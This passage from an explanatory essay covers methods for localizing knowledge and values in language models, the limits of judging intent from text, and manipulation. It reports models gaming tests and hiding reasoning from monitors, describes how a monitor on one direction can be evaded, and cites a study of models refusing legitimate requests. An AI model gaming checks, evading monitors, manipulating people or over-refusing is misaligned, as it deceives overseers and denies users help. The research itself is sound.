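Another approach controls which weights learn from which examples. Training normally adjusts every weight by following the gradient of the loss, but *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks parts of that gradient for chosen examples. In a language model with 303 million parameters, it blocked the gradient in every coordinate of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18, whenever the next token was "California". After training, adding a number to that coordinate made the model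 write about California.

This is the closest language-model counterpart to anchoring red. The coordinate also became associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, although the team had routed none of those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once part of a network specializes in some examples, it also handles related ones, so other parts get a weaker training signal to learn them. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but it is also a risk for dual-use knowledge, because benign virology is closely related to hazardous virology and may be absorbed with it.

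The team also routed 20 words, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to a small group of units in a larger model. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology, but by more, 1.94, on ordinary text. After a short repair on ordinary text and brief retraining on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text than before the deletion.

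Later versions do less damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and let articles classified as biology update only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. At any given level of general knowledge, deleting these heads and units removed more biology knowledge than leaving the articles out of training. The model then needed 350 steps of retraining to recover that knowledge, compared with 50 after the unlearning method RMU. The method required the equivalent of 5 to 6% more training compute.

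*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training it takes as much compute as training an ordinary model, whereas producing the same five versions of the model by filtering the data takes five times as much. The modules add at most 10% to the active feed-forward parameters. When labels are missing, the method is clearly better than filtering at removing knowledge. With only half the data labelled, a model without the relevant module had as much knowledge of the removed subjects as an ordinary model has after 60% of its training, whereas a model trained on filtered data had as much as an ordinary model has after 85%.

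These methods separate subjects, so a virology module contains vaccine research along with anything hazardous. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways of doing the same task, which is closer to separating acceptable from unacceptable use. Qwen3-8B was trained to solve arithmetic puzzles in code, and could cheat by writing a test that always passes or by removing a rule from the test. An automatic monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. When training penalized the cheating that the monitor detected, the model switched to removing the rule in about 26% of its answers.

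Ward and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and let the flagged answers update only a removable set of weights. After they deleted this set, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Training had never penalized the first trick, so it had not pushed the model towards the second. The method requires training the remaining weights on their own, using a separate set of tasks without opportunities to cheat.

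Developers can also hold an existing axis in place during fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds the penalty

α |r · h − r · h₀|

at every layer, where r is the original refusal direction, h is the current activation for a training token and h₀ is its activation before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 on reasoning and general dialogue raised the success rate of attacks from 6% to 61%. A strong penalty early in training held it to 20%, and adding 1,000 safety examples brought it down to 13%, with no loss in reasoning. Those examples alone gave 35%. Applying the strong penalty throughout training did reduce reasoning performance. The refusal direction here is the usual difference in means, so the method also preserves any confusion between harm and subject matter that the direction already has.

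### Anchoring acceptable use

Anchoring requires examples of a distinction but not a definition. This suits acceptable use, which people can often recognize even when they can't define it. In the colour experiment, a few labels pulled all the reds into place because colours with similar numbers are also similarly red, and networks tend to represent similar inputs similarly. Text lacks this advantage, because a benign virology question may differ from a hazardous one by only a few words, and two hazardous questions on different subjects may share no important words.

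Suppose a hazardous question and its benign partner both have a cosine of 0.8 with the chosen direction. Attraction gives the hazardous question a loss of 0.2 and its partner none, so training can reduce the loss by moving both closer to the anchor. Labelling the benign partner too and repelling it gives the pair a loss of

(1 − ẑ_haz · v) + max(0, ẑ_ben · v) = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

Only a representation that separates the two questions can reduce this to zero. Schwarz's matched requests could supply such pairs, but the anchor would also pick up any wording that consistently differs between the two sides.

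Deleting the red axis stops the network from producing red, but deleting an axis for acceptable use could leave the model's knowledge of virology intact and remove its ability to tell which questions to refuse. Such an axis would be more useful for monitoring requests or triggering refusals. Removing the hazardous knowledge itself would require confining it to its own weights, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when capabilities overlap substantially.

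It is also harder to make a language model use the axis. In the colour network, all information passes through four or five numbers. A transformer's residual stream has thousands of coordinates, and Fraser and Wielopolski raise the possibility that later layers could read the same distinction from other coordinates. One could check this by erasing the anchored coordinate, then testing whether a probe can still recover the distinction from the rest and whether refusals change. Errors are harder to measure than in the colour network, where the correct output is known exactly. The closest substitute for acceptable use is a set of matched questions on subjects that the anchoring examples left out, labelled by people who may disagree about the borderline cases.

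## Distinctions that no axis can carry

An anchored axis, like a probe or a steering vector, can only separate requests that differ somewhere in the text the model reads, so it can't distinguish two people who send the same words for opposite reasons. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape those antibodies. Whether the model should answer depends on who is asking and why, and the question doesn't contain that information.

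### No more than the text

Let X be the text of a request, A its acceptability, and h the activation that a trained model computes from X. Once training has fixed the weights, X determines h completely. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(A; h) ≤ I(A; X),

where I is mutual information, as before. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to probes. They showed that a model's representation of a sentence contains no more information about any property than the sentence itself, and exactly as much if no two sentences share a representation.

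Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers almost certainly meet this condition. If the starting weights are random, different texts have different activations at the last token, and training doesn't change that. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two texts with the same activation. The proof assumes smooth functions, which excludes the ReLU, and it doesn't cover models with weights rounded to low precision. Where the proof applies, some function of the activation can recover any distinction that the text contains, though perhaps not a linear one. No function can distinguish identical texts, because their activations are also identical.

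Training is still useful because it supplies the knowledge needed to interpret the text. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) measure how much a reader with limited knowledge can extract, and show that processing can increase this amount. Someone who knows no chemistry can't tell which of two questions about a synthesis is hazardous, but a model that has learned chemistry may represent the difference so clearly that a simple probe finds it. Under a weak assumption, though, no reader can extract more than I(A; X). Training can teach a model how often people who send a certain text mean harm, but not which of them do.

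### A hundred people with one question

Suppose 100 people send a model the same text and 10 of them mean harm. A model that answers everyone makes 10 errors, and one that refuses everyone makes 90. A model that refuses at random with probability q makes 10 + 80q errors on average, which is never below 10. A better axis, a larger model or more labelled examples would not lower this minimum, because all 100 messages produce the same activation.

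Now suppose the system can also check a credential, such as a biosafety certificate:

| Group | Legitimate | Harmful | Better response | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the credential | 85 | 1 | Answer | 1 |
| Doesn't show it | 5 | 9 | Refuse | 5 |

The minimum number of errors falls from 10 to 6, so more context can prevent errors that more training can't. The uncertainty about a sender's purpose starts at 0.47 bits. The text doesn't reduce it, but the credential reduces it by 0.26 bits.

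Counting errors treats refusing a legitimate user and helping a harmful one as equally bad. If helping a harmful user is K times as bad, then with the text alone it is better to refuse everyone once K exceeds 9. At K = 20, refusing everyone means 90 wrongful refusals, while answering only those with the credential is as bad as 20 + 5 = 25. Above K = 85, it is better to refuse everyone even when the credential is known, because helping the one harmful user who holds it is worse than refusing the 85 legitimate users who do.

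Similar reasoning appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, treating its response as a policy. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm people, but help with other tasks even if most users have bad intentions, because they could do little damage.

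A credential helps only if it is hard to fake. Suppose people type that they work in a vaccine laboratory instead of showing a certificate. If all 10 harmful users learn to type it too, the group making the claim has 85 legitimate and 10 harmful users, and the other group has 5 legitimate users. The best policy is again to answer everyone, which makes 10 errors. Anthropic accepts that unverified claims can make a benign purpose more or less likely, and that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the harm, but the claim may still be false.

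An axis fitted to Schwarz's matched requests could track words such as "authorized", which anyone can type. ConceptGuard's pairs also differ in their text, so neither set tests cases where the text is identical.

Wybitul proposes sorting a model's outputs into categories and requiring more verification for riskier ones, from an identity check that costs under $2 to a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. He estimates that even if every question about pathogens required verification, this would affect only 0.85% of queries. The proposal has not been trialed. Linking real identities to questions also creates a risk of surveillance, and researchers in countries without a recognized certificate could lose access.

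Developers already use versions of this idea. According to Anthropic's web page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists and security teams can apply for access to the model's advanced capabilities through verification programmes. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes a similar scheme for cybersecurity, in which OpenAI asks applicants for identification and a professional use case. The company adds that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", which is consistent with a few harmful users holding the credential.

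Better training helps when the text contains the difference. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a classifier that initially blocked a very broad range of biology. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, retrained it, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research. This could separate plainly benign questions from the rest, but when people send the same dual-use question for different purposes, no retraining could tell them apart, because the text is identical.

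### When the labellers disagree

People sometimes disagree about whether a request is acceptable even when the text contains everything relevant. If 60 of 100 labellers accept a request and 40 reject it, any single verdict contradicts at least 40 labels. Someone has to decide which norm applies, such as a country's law or an employer's policy.

An axis learned from such labels reflects the labellers. Suppose a model represents whether a request involves breaking the law along (1, 0) and whether it would injure someone along (0, 1). Each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of the other. One group of labellers rejects every illegal request and the other rejects every injurious one. If the first group supplies a share a of the labels, the difference in means between rejected and accepted requests is

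Δμ = 2(a, 1 − a).

When 70% of the labels come from the first group, the axis is (1.4, 0.6). When 30% do, it is (0.6, 1.4), about 44 degrees away, although the model has not changed. If 70% of labellers are in the first group and each request is labelled by majority vote, the axis becomes (2, 0), which leaves out the second group's norm. Fitting a separate axis to each group's labels would at least show how far apart the groups' axes are.

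There is some evidence that such groups exist. Anthropic (2023) asked members of the public to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They broadly agreed on most statements, but the voting platform identified two opinion groups. Agreement on general rules probably overstates agreement on particular cases, since people who all want the least dangerous response may disagree about which response that is.

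### Whether refusal follows a rule's legitimacy

Breaking an unjust rule can look much like breaking a just one, so requests to evade rules can test whether models respond to a norm or only to the appearance of wrongdoing. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) gave 18 model configurations from seven families up to 1,290 invented requests of this kind. In most, the rule did not deserve compliance because the authority behind it was illegitimate, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The remaining rules were just and served as a control.

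The models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade defective rules and 4.2% of requests to evade just ones. Refusal therefore varies with a rule's legitimacy, but weakly, since the models still refused 75.4% of the requests that deserved help by the study's standard. These refusals include sympathetic answers that gave the user no usable way around the rule.

Danger explains some of these refusals. More than half of the requests involving defective rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system. Without those requests, the models refused 59.6% of requests to evade defective rules, and the gap between defective and just rules widened from 20 percentage points to 33. Some of the remaining refusals may also be reasonable, because the model can't check the user's account. For example, a tenant who calls a landlord's rule discriminatory may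 have left out the reason for it.

Grok-4 helped most often with requests to evade defective rules, in 58.0% of cases, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade just ones. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive without being more discriminating. Whether it is more discriminating depends on the measure. The 24.5-point gap between its two rates is slightly larger than the average, but it was only 1.7 times as likely to help with a defective rule as with a just one, compared with about six times for the models overall.

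The models often discussed what was wrong with a rule before declining to help. A judge model found such discussion in 57.5% of responses about defective rules, though human reviewers thought the judge was too lenient. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that much of what a model represents about morality has little effect on its refusals. But Pattison and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so it is still unknown whether the models have an axis for legitimacy. One could look for such an axis with pairs of requests that involve the same rule and the same way around it but differ in one fact that makes the rule unjust. Steering along the resulting direction would show whether refusal depends on it.

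Disagreement about norms can't explain much of the result, because each case had to pass a check that a politically moderate, impartial person would see the injustice at once. The study therefore doesn't test contested rules.

### A thousand dimensions instead of one

Even a norm that everyone shares may need more than one direction to represent it. Africa and Irving reject a single axis from good to evil, but they hope that roughly 1,000 dimensions describe how a model's behaviours vary together. They base this hope on the same grouping of behaviours that may also explain emergent misalignment. If they are right, developers would have to specify far fewer things than a model's trillions of weights. Determining a linear rule with 1,000 unknown coefficients takes at least 1,000 labelled examples even without noise, which is a manageable number.

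The best reply is Africa and Irving's own warning that pressure on the known dimensions may push bad behaviour into others. Suppose a model cheats whenever a + b exceeds 1, where a is its reading along a known direction and b its reading along an unknown one. Training rewards the results of cheating but penalizes a. A model that starts at (1.2, 0) can keep the reward and avoid the penalty by moving to (0, 1.2), where it still cheats but a monitor on the known direction reads zero. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, penalizing one way of cheating similarly led the model to adopt another. Africa and Irving also cite work in which training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning taught the model to hide its reasoning without stopping the cheating.

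They don't think this makes intervention hopeless. They suggest constraining only broad statistics of behaviour, and choosing data early in training that leads the model towards a good character, instead of penalizing whatever a monitor detects at the end. One could test whether that avoids the problem by estimating the dimensions from one set of behaviours, changing the model along them, and then looking for bad behaviour with new tests and probes that weren't used in training. A first step would be to check how many dimensions it takes to predict behaviours left out of the estimate.

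Current evidence doesn't settle how many dimensions are needed. In the study that steered 67 behaviours, a single pattern was behind most of the side effects, which suggests that a few dimensions may be enough. But that pattern concerned how elaborate the answers were, which has little to do with values. Africa and Irving expect the structure to change as models surpass the people whose writing produced it, so even a correct description of today's models could go out of date.

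### Manipulation and the idea of free will

Another objection is that some value-laden concepts have no precise meaning for an axis to capture. Steven Byrnes argues this about manipulation and related notions such as empowerment and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. People's goals are partly unsettled and change with what they hear, so an adviser and a manipulator both change what someone wants. Byrnes thinks people tell the two apart by judging whose free will started an action. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the act seems to come from Bob.

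People's desires depend on their biology and surroundings, but this way of thinking treats free will as a cause that has no causes of its own. The better an AI system can predict someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was truly theirs. By this argument, the concept is simple only within a mistaken picture of how people work. Byrnes fears that a very capable system with other goals would gradually shift people's norms towards those goals while classifying its influence as helpful advice.

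Byrnes also considers ways to define manipulation without appealing to free will. One could forbid the system to change what people want, but true information does that too. One could require it to be indifferent to what people come to believe, but then it would be bad at explaining anything difficult. Or one could compare people's conclusions with those they would reach after ideal reflection, but he doubts that these are well defined and knows no way to train a system to aim for them.

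One commenter on the essay defines a central case of manipulation without mentioning free will: a system says something false or partial that predictably leads a person to act on a mistaken belief and so serve the system's ends. This definition covers deception but not persuasion by carefully chosen truths. Another commenter argues that any general intelligence has to divide problems into parts and keep the parts from overwriting one another's goals, so a natural concept of non-manipulation probably exists, even if nobody can state it yet.

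The strongest reply here is that people can judge case by case what counts as manipulation, and a system can learn from their verdicts without a precise definition. Byrnes answers that a system able to shift people's judgement could also shift the standard. His argument concerns future AI that learns the way brains do, and he declines to comment on language models. Language models may be easier to handle in one respect, because a concept doesn't have to be coherent to have a direction. A model trained on human writing could represent what people call manipulation as readily as what they call unlucky.

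Anthropic takes a similar approach, defining manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". The terms "illegitimate" and "rational agency" leave much of what Byrnes finds obscure unexplained, but Anthropic also gives examples, such as bribery and exploiting psychological weaknesses, that people can often recognize in a conversation.

If Byrnes's argument extends to language models, an axis fitted to familiar examples should fail in cases where the usual signs of manipulation don't all occur together. Examples include a true statement chosen to change someone's goals, pressure that the person agreed to in advance, and influence that the person resents now but endorses later. Researchers could have people from several cultures label these cases, then check whether the axis predicts the labels and whether it still affects the answers of more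 capable models. If the axis fails where the labellers agree, the fault is in the model or the method, but no single axis can match all the labellers when they disagree.
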